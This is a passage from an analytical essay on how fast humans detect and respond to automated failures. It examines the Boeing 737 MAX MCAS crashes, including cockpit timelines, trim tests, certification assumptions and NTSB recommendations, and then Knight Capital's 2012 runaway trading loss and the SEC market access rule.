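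Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, puts the crash 13 minutes after take-off. The pilots had about 8 minutes to intervene, from the first MCAS input to impact. They clearly noticed something was wrong. They had asked a controller to confirm their altitude and speed, which suggests that the conflicting instruments took up some of their attention.

For much of those 8 minutes, the Lion Air pilots were probably less than half a minute from serious trouble. On Flight 302, two inputs with little correction between them moved the stabilizer from 4.6 to 0.4 units in 28 seconds. The Lion Air pilots kept restoring that margin by trimming after every input, but lost it after a few incomplete corrections in a row.

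### Ethiopian 302, second by second

Flight 302's left sensor failed just after lift-off. It soon read 74.5 degrees, while the right one read about 15. The table combines the Ethiopian bureau's interim report with its final report, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (EAIB, 2022). Times run from the first MCAS input, at 05:40:00 UTC.

| Seconds | Event | Stabilizer (units) |
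|---|---|---|
| −76 | Left sensor fails; captain's stick shaker starts | |
| −37 | Autopilot engages at the third attempt | 5.6 |
| −4 | Autopilot disconnects itself | 4.6 |
| 0 | First MCAS input, lasting 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 14 | Captain trims nose up for 2 seconds | 2.1 to 2.4 |
| 22 | Second MCAS input, which the captain cuts short | 2.4 to 0.4 |
| 28 | Captain trims nose up for 9 seconds | 0.4 to 2.3 |
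| 35 | First officer suggests cutout | |
| 38 | Switches move to cutout | 2.3 |
| 43 | Third MCAS command, with no effect | 2.3 |
| 81 | Speed passes the 340-knot limit | |
| 111 | First officer tries the trim wheel for 5 seconds | |
| 191 | Power is back on; two brief nose-up trim inputs, about 32 seconds before impact | to 2.3 |
| 201 | Fourth MCAS input, lasting 5 seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 224 | Recording ends | |

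No instrument recorded the position of the cutout switches. Investigators inferred it from the cockpit conversation and from the third MCAS command, which did not move the stabilizer.

The Ethiopian crew needed 38 seconds to detect the problem, decide on a response and move the switches. That is 17% of the 224 seconds between the first MCAS input and the end of the recording. If moving the switches had been enough, the time margin would have been almost 490%. But the nuclear method counts execution as lasting until the plant reaches the intended condition, and by that standard the crew never finished. More than four fifths of the 224 seconds came after the crew had chosen the right switches, whereas in Tempe most of the time went on diagnosis.

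The captain's 9 seconds of trim cancelled the second MCAS input but almost none of the first. When the power went off, the stabilizer was still 2.3 units below its position before MCAS began.

The aircraft was also accelerating. The sensor fault had made the captain's altitude read low, so the automatic throttle did not reduce thrust at the usual height after take-off. A growing mismatch between the left and right airspeed readings then stopped the flight computer from sending valid thrust commands. The pilots got no explicit alert about this, and the engines stayed at take-off thrust. Speed rose from 267 knots, shortly after the first MCAS input, to 332 knots at cutout, and later settled between 360 and 375 knots.

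While the power was off, the pilots pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds (about 43 kilograms). The nose rose when both pulled and sank when only one did. To try the wheel, the first officer had to leave the captain pulling alone, and after 5 seconds he reported that it was not working.

### Why the wheel was too heavy

The trim wheel has to move the stabilizer against the force of the air. Boeing calculated that the first officer would have needed to apply 42 to 53 pounds of force (about 19 to 24 kilograms) to the handle. He would have had to sustain that force for about 40 turns to bring the aircraft back into trim. Even at one turn a second, an optimistic rate at that load, this would have taken about 40 seconds.

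In July 2019 the Ethiopian investigators tested the trim wheel in a 737 MAX training simulator in Addis Ababa. They set the stabilizer at 2.5 units, close to its position on Flight 302, and tried to trim the nose up at three speeds.

| Speed (knots) | Setting for level flight | Mistrim (units) | Turns needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 6.8 | 4.3 | 64.5 | Wheel barely moved; less than one turn |
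| 250 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 55.5 | Wheel did not move |
| 300 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 42 | Wheel did not move |

Flying slower reduces the air load but increases the mistrim, because a slower aircraft needs more nose-up trim to stay level. So at 220 knots the pilots could still barely turn the wheel. Starting from 4.5 units at the same speed, they completed two turns with only some difficulty. To rely on the wheel, a crew needed both a moderate speed and a stabilizer already close to trim.

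Tests on a rig at Boeing in Seattle measured the force needed to turn the wheel. At 340 knots, it took 21 pounds with the aircraft in trim and between 30 and 40 pounds with 1.5 units of mistrim. At 1.5 units, nobody could turn the wheel with one hand, but they could with two. The rig could not reproduce the accident's 2.5 units. If force rises linearly with mistrim, starting from 21 pounds in trim and reaching 35 pounds (the middle of the measured range) at 1.5 units, then 2.5 units would need about 44 pounds, which agrees with Boeing's calculation. The investigators expected the wheel to be even harder to turn above 340 knots, where Flight 302 was flying.

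Simulator runs by a US crew, described in AVweb's *Rollercoaster Technique Could Have Helped 737 MAX Crews*, also suggested that the trim wheel alone might not be enough to correct an aircraft flying so fast and so far out of trim. In the rollercoaster technique, which is an old one, pilots briefly stop pulling back on the control column to ease the load on the stabilizer, then crank the wheel while the nose drops. The aircraft loses height during this, and Flight 302 was only 1,500 feet above the airfield when its crew cut power to the electric trim.

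The time available to a 737 crew in this situation therefore depended on the aircraft's trim, speed and thrust. On the first Lion Air flight, the aircraft was near trim and at a moderate speed, so the crew could move the cutout switches and keep flying until they could land. The Ethiopian crew moved the same switches with 2.5 units of mistrim and take-off thrust. One person could not then turn the trim wheel, and two people could not keep pulling hard enough on the column for long.

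### Was Flight 302 recoverable?

The Ethiopian investigators named MCAS as the only probable cause. Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments* quotes them as citing repeated nose-down inputs and MCAS's "unrecoverable activation system". The NTSB and the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, had taken part in the investigation. They agreed that MCAS contributed, but objected that the report left out the crew's actions. The Ethiopian bureau did not append their final comments to its report, so both agencies published them separately, which is unusual.

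According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the NTSB responded that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures. It wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and their management of thrust.

The recorder data support the NTSB on electric trim. During the captain's 9-second input, the stabilizer moved 1.9 units, or about 0.2 units a second. When he let go, it was about 2.5 units short of the setting for level flight at that speed. Another 12 seconds on the switch would have brought it to that setting. MCAS could not have interfered during that time, because the switch overrode it. After letting go, the crew would have had 5 seconds to cut power to the trim motor.

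By this estimate, the crew needed about 50 to 55 seconds from the first MCAS input to reach a safe state, but they moved the switches after 38 seconds. According to the BEA, they did so while the captain was still trimming; according to the Ethiopian report, they did so about a second after he stopped. In either case, cutting the power ended the correction too early. The crew might have survived if they had kept trimming and cut the power later.

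Electric trim still worked at 191 seconds, when the two brief inputs moved the stabilizer slightly nose up at about 367 knots. A sustained input of about 12 seconds could probably have restored trim then. Instead, the short inputs started the 5-second timer for the fourth MCAS input. "Unrecoverable" is therefore too strong for the flight as a whole, and it does not fit the first Lion Air flight, whose crew stopped the same software and landed.

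It is much closer to the truth for the two and a half minutes when the power was off. In a simulator session, the Ethiopian investigators left the stabilizer at 2.3 units with the switches in cutout, and a pilot tried and failed to return to the airport using only the elevator while adjusting thrust by hand. This was a single attempt in a training simulator, but together with the wheel tests it suggests that reducing thrust after cutout would not have been enough. To recover, the crew probably had to turn the power back on, which also turned MCAS back on.

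Thrust mattered more before cutout. The BEA's criticism starts at the sensor failure, 76 seconds before MCAS first acted. The BEA says the disagreeing airspeeds called for a checklist in which the crew turns off the autopilot and automatic throttle, raises the nose to 10 degrees and sets the engines at 80% of their rated fan speed. The engines were running at about 94%. At a lower speed, the column and the wheel would have been under less load, and the crew would have had longer to deal with MCAS before the aircraft reached the speed limit.

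The checklist would not have prevented MCAS from acting, however, because with the sensor still reading high, MCAS would have started as soon as the crew raised the flaps with the autopilot off. The BEA also faults the captain for repeatedly trying to engage the autopilot during a stall warning, which went against procedure. The autopilot, using false readings from the same sensor, put the aircraft into a descent, but it did not set off MCAS, which acted only with the autopilot off. SKYbrary wrongly states that MCAS needed the autopilot to be on. The first MCAS input came 4 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, when the flaps finished retracting.

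The pilots' failure to reduce thrust later in the flight is harder to explain. The captain's display wrongly showed that he was flying below the minimum safe speed, and his stick shaker was warning of a stall, both of which are reasons to keep thrust high. But the overspeed warning was also sounding, and even his faulty instruments showed a speed close to the upper limit. Both pilots mentioned the speed within seconds of the warning.

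The NTSB's claim about existing procedures is weaker than its claim about electric trim. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin describing the repeated inputs and the 5-second restart. Boeing warned that the stabilizer could reach its nose-down limit unless pilots counteracted the inputs completely and also used the cutout switches. But the bulletin referred to a checklist that, as the NTSB summarized it in 2019, told pilots to hold the column, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, cut power to the electric trim and then trim by hand. That summary has no step for restoring trim electrically first. According to AVweb, Boeing also did not say that pilots might be unable to move the trim wheel.

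The BEA adds that Ethiopian Airlines distributed the new information only through an electronic document system, which could not show whether pilots had understood it. The first officer, who had 361 hours of flying experience, remembered the cutout switches, but the crew missed the need to finish trimming before using them.

The NTSB noted in its 2019 report that simultaneous alerts add to pilots' workload. It found that the three crews responded differently from one another, and that none gave the prompt response Boeing had assumed when it assessed MCAS. These findings are compatible with the NTSB's later view that Flight 302 was recoverable. In the terms of the US nuclear regulator's fire guide, stopping MCAS was feasible, since one crew did it, but one success among three crews is poor evidence that it was reliable.

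Boeing later changed the software. In a statement on the Indonesian final report, it said that MCAS would act only if both sensors agreed, would act only once in response to a false reading, and would never push the nose down harder than pilots could override with the column. A crew that did not recognise the fault should then be able to hold the nose up by pulling on the column, without having to restore trim every few seconds.

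## The four-second pilot response assumed for the 737 MAX

When Boeing assessed how dangerous a false MCAS activation would be, it assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. On all three flights, the first MCAS input ran for 9 or 10 seconds before anyone trimmed against it. The pilots may have pulled on the column sooner, but that did not stop MCAS.

The four-second response time was an assumption in Boeing's safety assessment, not a requirement for pilots. It helped determine how much protection the aircraft needed against a false activation.

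### How an assumed response time affects the design

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs in the United States. Manufacturers list the ways a system could fail and rate the effect of each failure. The more severe the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. Engineers use conventional limits for how often failures with each rating may occur on airliners.

| Rating | Effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour |
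|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Less control, less redundancy or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, possibly a few deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

A design must also prevent any single failure from being catastrophic. The NTSB explains that the requirements for equipment, crew procedures and training therefore depend on the rating.

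A failure's severity rating can depend on how soon the pilots act. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS moves the stabilizer about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing expected pilots to overcome easily. In 10 seconds it moves the stabilizer about 2.5 degrees. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes 10 seconds as a certification threshold for some failures, but the ratings are defined by outcome, so a slow response makes a failure catastrophic only if it leads to a crash.

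Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as "major". According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, that rating did not require redundant features such as a second angle-of-attack sensor.

Boeing used the more severe "hazardous" rating for MCAS failures during less usual manoeuvres, but this did not set a stricter limit on how often MCAS could fail. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from several countries' aviation authorities, describes the calculation in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Boeing had to keep the probability of the hazardous outcome below 1 in 10 million, and assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in such a manoeuvre when MCAS failed. MCAS could therefore fail once in 10,000 hours, ten times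 as often as the "major" rating allowed. The panel said this was not a standard way to show that a system was safe.

### Where the four seconds came from

The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the four-second figure to two FAA advisory circulars, one on flight testing and one on autopilots and related systems. A test pilot who triggers a fault knows it is coming and could correct it at once. To make the test more realistic, the pilot has to wait before responding, often 1 second for recognition and another 3 seconds for reaction.

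The four seconds cover recognition and reaction and end when the pilot begins to act, so they include time for detection and diagnosis but not for actuation. The House Transportation Committee describes them as the time in which pilots complete the procedure, but the autopilot circular specifies only when test pilots may start to act.

Manufacturers seem to have treated this minimum wait as a prediction that airline pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. They had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so nobody had to show that one second was long enough.

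The 3-second part goes back at least to a 1968 circular, written when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The panel found no studies that supported the figure, and several that suggested it was too short. In FAA research, private and other non-airline pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to faults. A NASA study found that working airline pilots also took substantially longer than the FAA's guidance suggested, even when they expected the event.

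An FAA test of how an aircraft handles when out of trim also uses a three-second figure. Boeing multiplied 3 seconds by the normal electric trim rate of 0.2 units a second and tested the MAX with 0.6 units of mistrim. Using the MCAS rate would have given 0.8 units. Flight 302 was about 2.5 units out of trim when its crew cut power to the electric trim.

A slow response can also make the correction take longer, because the trim wheel gets harder to turn as speed and mistrim increase. The panel asked the FAA to ensure that the checklist for a runaway stabilizer, one that moves without a pilot's command, stressed restoring trim electrically. It also asked the FAA to allow for the possibility that crews would use the cutout switches too soon.

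### What Boeing left out of its simulator tests

To test the pilots' response, Boeing moved the simulator's stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The trim wheel turned, the nose dropped and the column became heavier. Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots felt no stick shaker and saw no warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing the response to a false activation, regardless of the cause. But the cause determined what other problems the pilots would face. On all three flights, the crews were already dealing with the stick shaker and conflicting instruments when the stabilizer began to move.

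Boeing also treated repeated activations as no worse than a single one. In June 2016 a test pilot found during a flight that MCAS was undoing his trim inputs. According to emails obtained by the House Transportation Committee, one engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another employee wrote that a pilot countering MCAS could over time end up badly out of trim, but did not consider this a safety problem. Attendees at a meeting that month concluded that a faulty sensor did not require a redesign.

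The four-second figure is poorly suited to repeated activations. A pilot might respond to each one in four seconds, but nose-down trim would still build up if the corrections were too short, as happened near the end of Flight 610.

Boeing had expanded MCAS a few months earlier, giving it more authority and letting it act at lower speeds. Pilots then re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator and kept its rating. But Boeing did not redo its earlier analysis of single and multiple failures. In that work, it had identified false readings from an angle-of-attack sensor but had not analysed them, relying instead on engineering judgement.

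### The pilot who took more than 10 seconds

By then Boeing had evidence that four seconds might be too short. In a 1 November 2012 email, an engineer discussed simulator sessions in which the stabilizer ran away during a wind-up turn, which test pilots tighten steadily to raise the angle of attack. One pilot, working closely with a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. Another, with less teamwork, took more than 10 seconds to use the cutout switches and found the condition catastrophic.

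The engineer asked whether to keep the "hazardous" rating or raise it to "catastrophic", on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". The pilot who had reacted faster replied that the question needed more analysis, according to Aviation Week.

Between 2015 and 2018, six versions of an internal Boeing document on MCAS gave four seconds as a typical pilot reaction time. With that reaction time, an MCAS failure was hazardous if the pilots were trained to recognise it and worked as a team. If they took more than 10 seconds to react, the failure was catastrophic because they could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding. Boeing found no record of sharing any of these versions with the FAA.

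Two pilots are too few to show how often crews would be late. The wind-up turn was also more demanding than an ordinary climb, which may have made the outcome worse. But these were test pilots who faced no misleading warnings, and the session took place before Boeing expanded MCAS. The result showed that the rating depended on an uncertain number, though it could not provide a better average than four seconds. Boeing could have tested more crews or designed MCAS so that a slow response was survivable.

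### The FAA's risk analysis after Lion Air 610

The FAA made a similar assumption after the first crash. On 7 November 2018 it issued an emergency directive telling crews to use the runaway stabilizer checklist. On 3 December its staff estimated the risk that would remain if Boeing never fixed MCAS. They assumed that 99 of 100 crews would respond correctly and, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), would do so within 10 seconds.

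Even so, they projected about 15 more fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the 30-year life of a fleet they expected to grow to 4,800 aircraft. AIN gives the number of crashes as "as many as 15", and the House Transportation Committee gives it as more than 15.

If 1 crew in 100 fails, the projected 15 crashes imply about 1,500 false activations. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, there is one false activation every 290,000 hours, which is comfortably within the limit for a "major" failure. There is also one crash every 29 million hours, which is about 35 times the rate allowed for a "catastrophic" failure, so whether the aircraft looked acceptable depended on which rating applied.

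The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing prepared new software, expected by July 2019. The FAA's analysis helps to explain this decision, because the fleet was still small. The next table scales the FAA's projection to other failure rates, assuming an average of 387 aircraft, the fleet's size in March 2019, over the seven months from December to July.

| Share of crews that fail | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes before July 2019 |
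|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (FAA) | 15 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 1.2 |

Under the FAA's assumption, the chance of another crash before the fix was about 2%. By December 2018, two crews were known to have faced the fault, and one had crashed. Two flights are too few to establish a failure rate of 1 in 2, but they did not support the assumed rate of 1 in 100. The directive might have helped later crews, but its effect was untested.

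The 10-second figure was optimistic too. If the median crew takes four seconds and response times follow the lognormal curve used for nuclear operators, sigma has to be about 0.39 for 99% of crews to respond within 10 seconds. Only about 1 crew in 400 would then take 12 seconds or longer, but the Ethiopian captain took at least that long to trim against the first input.

### Boeing's and the FAA's reasons

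Boeing's main defence was that it had followed the rules. It told the NTSB that its assumptions came from FAA guidance and that it used the same ones for flight controls on all its models. It expected pilots to notice the turning trim wheel, the heavier column or the change in flight path, and to counter the movement with ordinary use of the controls. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow a memorised checklist.

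This reasoning works better for a stabilizer that keeps moving. MCAS moved the stabilizer in separate bursts, so the fault looked different from the one in the checklist.

Boeing representatives told American Airlines pilots in November 2018 that MCAS did not have a single point of failure because the trained pilot was part of the system. One of the pilots objected that the Lion Air crew had not known MCAS was on the aircraft. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, also defended relying on pilots, telling the House Transportation Committee that the cockpit's design philosophy depended on pilots intervening.

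The FAA had removed a reference to MCAS from its draft directive. Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, explained that an unfamiliar name might confuse crews and lead them to troubleshoot MCAS when they needed to deal with a runaway stabilizer. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed, arguing that the signs of an MCAS failure differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer, so directing pilots to the runaway stabilizer checklist slowed their diagnosis.

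Boeing claimed that it had complied with the rules, and an FAA office's draft review from early 2019 found no violations, although it listed some of the assumptions as areas for improvement. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong, according to CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes*.

### The NTSB's seven recommendations

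In September 2019 the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings would affect pilots. Simultaneous warnings divide pilots' attention and make it harder to choose the right checklist. The NTSB compared the MAX crashes with the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew identify blocked airspeed sensors.

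The NTSB was also concerned that other aircraft might have the same weakness, because the FAA allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond promptly without telling them clearly how to account for multiple warnings. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry had found that methods for predicting human error were unsatisfactory. The NTSB thought better methods probably existed by 2019, but the FAA did not require manufacturers to use them.

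It made seven recommendations to the FAA.

| Number | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| A-19-10 | Make Boeing consider all possible warnings in its MAX safety assessments, and improve the design, procedures or training where needed |
| A-19-11 | Require the same for all other US-certified airliners |
| A-19-12 | Tell foreign regulators about A-19-11 |
| A-19-13 | Develop methods for checking assumptions about pilot response |
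| A-19-14 | Put those methods into rules and guidance, and re-examine the existing assumptions |
| A-19-15 | Develop design standards for tools that help pilots see which failure to deal with first |
| A-19-16 | Require those tools on airliners |

None of these proposes a replacement for four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review went further in October 2019, recommending that the FAA base response times on scientific studies that allow for surprise. It also called for manufacturers to justify a response time for each failure, taking all the accompanying warnings into account.

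### What the FAA has changed since

The clearest change is Boeing's new software for the MAX, which limits three of the safety issues listed in the FAA's (2022) summary of the aircraft's review: the use of a single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of trim MCAS could apply. A crew's survival should therefore depend much less on a quick response. This meets much of A-19-10.

After the MAX investigations, Congress directed the FAA to implement specific NTSB recommendations, citing them by number, as the NTSB noted in 2026. The FAA also updated its general rules for assessing system failures. It published a proposal, *System Safety Assessments*, in December 2022 and adopted a final rule in August 2024. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged it to speed up this work, which stemmed from recommendations made in 2001. The rule deals mainly with how manufacturers analyse failures,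 including hidden ones that become dangerous when something else fails.

There is less visible progress on the response time itself. The undated list in the FAA's *Human Factors in Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)* still includes both circulars that the four-second assumption is based on. It also includes a 1988 circular on system safety that the FAA replaced in 2024, so the list may be out of date. In August 2026 the FAA was seeking comments on new human factors guidance, but AIN's *FAA Seeks Input on Updated Flightdeck Controls Draft Advisory Circular* (2026) describes the guidance as covering cockpit controls such as touchscreens, switches and knobs.

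Much of the visible work on the subject of A-19-13 has come from industry. A working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) made pilot response time one of twelve topics in its review of the MAX recommendations, GAMA (2023). It then sent the FAA and three foreign regulators a report on predicting crew errors, *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024). In December 2025, more than six years after the NTSB's recommendations, the group followed with *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025), which addresses which pilots should take part in scenario-based human factors tests.

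## Knight Capital's 45 minutes, 2012

On the morning of 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market over about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Unlike the 737 MAX crews, who had a checklist that suited the fault poorly, Knight's staff had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so they searched for the cause while the orders kept going out.

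Knight was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares so that investors can trade at any time. It accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of the failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

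### The old code on the eighth server

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges and other trading venues. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight no longer used. When Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded for each customer's order, and Power Peg stopped sending smaller orders once the customer's order was filled.

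Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if anything activated it.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. Setting the flag to "yes" would send an order to the new programme on servers with the new code, but would still start Power Peg on any server with the old code.

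Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

When trading began on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which sent small orders in rapid succession for each customer's order, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but it did not pass this information to the router.

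Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 trades per customer order. The trades totaled 397 million shares, an average of about 100 per trade. A limit on the size of each order sent to the market would probably not have caught the fault, because those orders were small and only their total was abnormal.

### From the first e-mail to the last order

The SEC gives no minute-by-minute times after the market opened at 9:30. Press reports fill some of the gap.

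| Time (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | First automated e-mail about the fault |
| 8:01 to 9:30 | 97 such e-mails reach Knight staff |
| 9:30 | Market opens; senior staff see large positions building up |
| About 9:35 | NYSE officials call Knight |
| Not recorded | Knight removes the new code from seven servers |
| 9:58 | NYSE trading volume peaks |
| About 10:15 | Unintended orders have stopped |

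The e-mails began when the router processed some orders for pre-market trading. They included the router's name and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Someone who followed up the first one would have had 89 minutes to find the missing code before the market opened. But the wording would not have seemed urgent, since Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier and would have expected it to be disabled.

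By the time the market opened, senior staff could detect the problem without the e-mails, because they could see a large volume of shares accumulating in an account that Knight used for trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. They could not see where the shares came from, because the account also held positions from other sources. Their monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy and gave inaccurate figures. It raised no alarms and did not display the limit for each account, so staff had to remember the limits.

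The exchange's chief executive said it contacted Knight within minutes of the opening bell, according to Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*. A Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), says the exchange called at about 9:35 and that Knight's traders and supervisors struggled to find the problem in their systems. The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the events.

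Knight left the search for the cause mainly to its technology team, which worked on the live system. The team looked through eight sets of software before finding the cause, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked To Dormant Software*. At some point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly.

Going back to the previous version made the problem worse. This is a common first response to a bad software update, and Knight had good reason to suspect code that had gone into use that morning. But the previous version had been harmless only because nothing was activating Power Peg. Customers' orders now carried the reused flag, so they started Power Peg on the seven servers as well.

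Trading volume gives a rough idea of how the fault developed. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues compared NYSE volume that morning with the average for the previous seven days. It was 12% higher in the first minute and 116% higher in the third. It peaked at 9:58 at about six times the average, then fell sharply and was nearly back to normal by 10:15. The peak might reflect the removal of the new code, but no published removal time confirms this.

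It isn't clear who stopped the orders. The SEC writes that Knight stopped sending them but does not explain how. The Journal reports that the NYSE called several times and then decided to shut the firm off. Both could be true, since Knight was also sending orders to other venues.

### Where the 45 minutes went

Even if nobody at Knight realised that something was wrong until the exchange called at about 9:35, detection took only about 5 of the 45 minutes, or 11%. Diagnosis and actuation took the other 40.

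Actuation was probably brief. Securities professionals told Bloomberg News that a firm can usually disable a trading program instantly. David Lauer, a former trader at a high-speed firm, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a minute or two would have surprised him. Diagnosis therefore probably took most of the 45 minutes, perhaps as much as 89%. Diagnosis also took most of the time in the Tempe crash.

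The team had to find the old code and the reused flag to repair the software, but not to stop the losses. For that, they needed to know only that Knight was sending unintended orders and which connection to cut. The unread e-mails named the router, but nobody used them in the search.

Disconnecting was a harder decision for Knight than for many trading firms. Other high-speed traders can stop whenever they sense trouble, according to Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012), but market makers like Knight have to stay in the market unless there is a major error. Disconnecting over a false alarm would also have interrupted service to Knight's customers. These concerns could explain a few minutes of hesitation, but they are a poor explanation for 45, because the exception for major errors plainly applied once Knight had built up billions of dollars of unexplained shares.

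Disconnecting the router, SMARS, would also have been less drastic than closing the firm. SMARS handled roughly 1% or more of US share trading, compared with about 10% for Knight as a whole. If staff had known early that the fault was in the router, they could have disconnected it and left much of the business running.

The SEC criticised Knight for having no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and said its technologists needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Such guidance could have specified a trigger, such as any unexplained position above a set size, and named a person with authority to act on it. Staff could then have disconnected the system without first finding the cause.

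### What each minute cost

Dividing the totals by 45 minutes gives these averages.

| | Total | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trades | 4 million | 1,500 a second |
| Unwanted positions | $6.65 billion | $2.5 million a second |
| Eventual loss | $460 million | $10 million a minute |

Knight's unwanted positions were $3.5 billion of shares it had bought in 80 stocks and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning in 74 others. It eventually lost about 7% of their combined value, partly because its own orders had moved prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by over 10%.

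Judging by the volume figures, the orders started slowly and were heaviest around 9:58, so stopping them in the first few minutes would probably have saved more than the average rates imply. At the average rate, Knight would have lost about $50 million by the time the exchange called at 9:35, but the actual loss by then was probably lower.

How long Knight had to stop the orders depends on how large a loss is taken as the limit. Knight lost $35.4 million in May 2012, when problems at the Nasdaq exchange disrupted trading in newly listed Facebook shares, and it stayed in business. At $10 million a minute, it had about three and a half minutes from the opening bell to keep the August loss to that size. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) gives the firm's second-quarter revenue as $289 million, which it would have lost in about 29 minutes.

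Stopping the orders did not put Knight in a safe state, because it still held the positions and would have lost more if prices had moved further against it. The loss became final only when Knight sold the shares, which Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report Goldman Sachs agreed to buy at a discount. The NYSE reviewed 140 stocks and cancelled trades in six, where prices had moved at least 30% from the start of trading. Within a week, investors put in $400 million and took over most of the company.

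### The $2 million limit

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares. The limit was not linked to the software that sent orders, so exceeding it had no effect.

At the average rate of $2.5 million a second, the account would have passed the limit in about 0.8 seconds. The orders seem to have started slowly, so the real time was probably longer. But even at a hundredth of that rate, the account would have passed the limit in about 80 seconds, several minutes before the exchange called.

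If an automatic control had blocked new orders at exactly $2 million and Knight had lost 7% on the shares, the loss would have been about $140,000. In practice, some orders would have got through after the limit. A control using figures ten seconds old would have let through another $25 million of shares at the average rate, for a loss of under $2 million, still far less than Knight lost while it searched for the cause.

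An automatic limit like this can also stop trading when nothing is wrong. Uber held back its car's emergency braking because it feared false alarms, and a trading firm may hesitate to use automatic limits for a similar reason. The SEC does not state how often Knight's account passed $2 million on ordinary days. If it regularly did, Knight would have needed a higher limit, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds at the average rate.

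One of Knight's trading groups already used strategies that automatically stopped trading when their losses or profits went beyond set limits. Knight had not applied such shutdowns to the firm as a whole.

### The SEC's market access rule

The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, less than two years earlier to prevent this kind of failure. The rule applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar trading venue. Most of it took effect in July 2011, and the SEC extended the deadline for some requirements to November.

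The rule requires a broker to have controls that

- block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- reject orders that look wrong in price or size, or that duplicate earlier ones, whether they appear singly or over a short period
- restrict trading systems to authorised people
- send reports of completed trades to surveillance staff immediately.

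The broker must control these checks itself, with limited exceptions, and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify each year that the checks comply.

The first two requirements apply before an order reaches the market. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, shows why with the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to detect the problem, the program will already have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

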